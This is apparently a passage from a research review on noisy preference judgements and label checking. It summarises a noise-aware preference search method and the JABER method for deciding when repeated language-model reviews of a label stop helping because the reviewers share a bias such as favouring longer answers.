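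Here σ²(*x*) is the variance of the noise in judging option *x*, *a* sets its overall size, and *q*(*x*) is higher when there are more examples near *x*. If *a* is 1 and one option is better than another by 1, a user picks the better one 76% of the time when *q* is 0 for both options, and 97% of the time when *q* is 2 for both.

Sinaga and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions and on existing data about people's preferences for sushi and candy. It dealt better with noise that varies between options, but the noise map stays fixed during the search, so the method does not model drift. The method may also produce something like anchoring, because the program avoids options rated as hard to judge, which often leads it back towards the user's examples. The search succeeded faster when the examples were closer to the best option, so poorly chosen examples could slow it.

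### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

Developers often check a label by asking someone else to review it. This works poorly if the reviewer has the same bias as the first rater. Yang, Liwang and colleagues give the example of a label that marks one chatbot answer as better than another. If language models with similar biases review the label, they may all approve it only because the preferred answer is longer. In *JABER* (2026), they propose a method that tracks both the possibility that the label is right and the possibility that a shared bias makes a wrong label look right.

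Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and reviewers approve right labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, two approvals raise the chance that the label is right to 97%, and ten make it practically certain. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that reviewers share a bias that makes them approve a wrong label 80% of the time too. Two approvals then raise the chance to only 87%, and further approvals can't raise it above 89%.

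The program must therefore decide when another review is no longer worth its cost. It can accept the label, request another review, have someone label the item from scratch, send the item to a final arbiter, or leave it unresolved. A fresh label can help where a review does not, because the bias may affect it differently.

In synthetic tests where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, Yang and colleagues' method reduced the combined cost of errors and checks by 4.65% on average compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced it by 10.05%. When tested with language models on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, the method made no labelling errors, and its cost was 2.67% lower than with separate tracking and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning.

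These gains depend on knowing how often reviewers approve right and wrong labels, with and without the bias. Researchers can measure these rates for factual claims, but a preference between two answers has no correct label independent of the people judging it. The method also assumes that the bias stays constant while a label is under review, and it does not track changes in a rater's judgement over a session.
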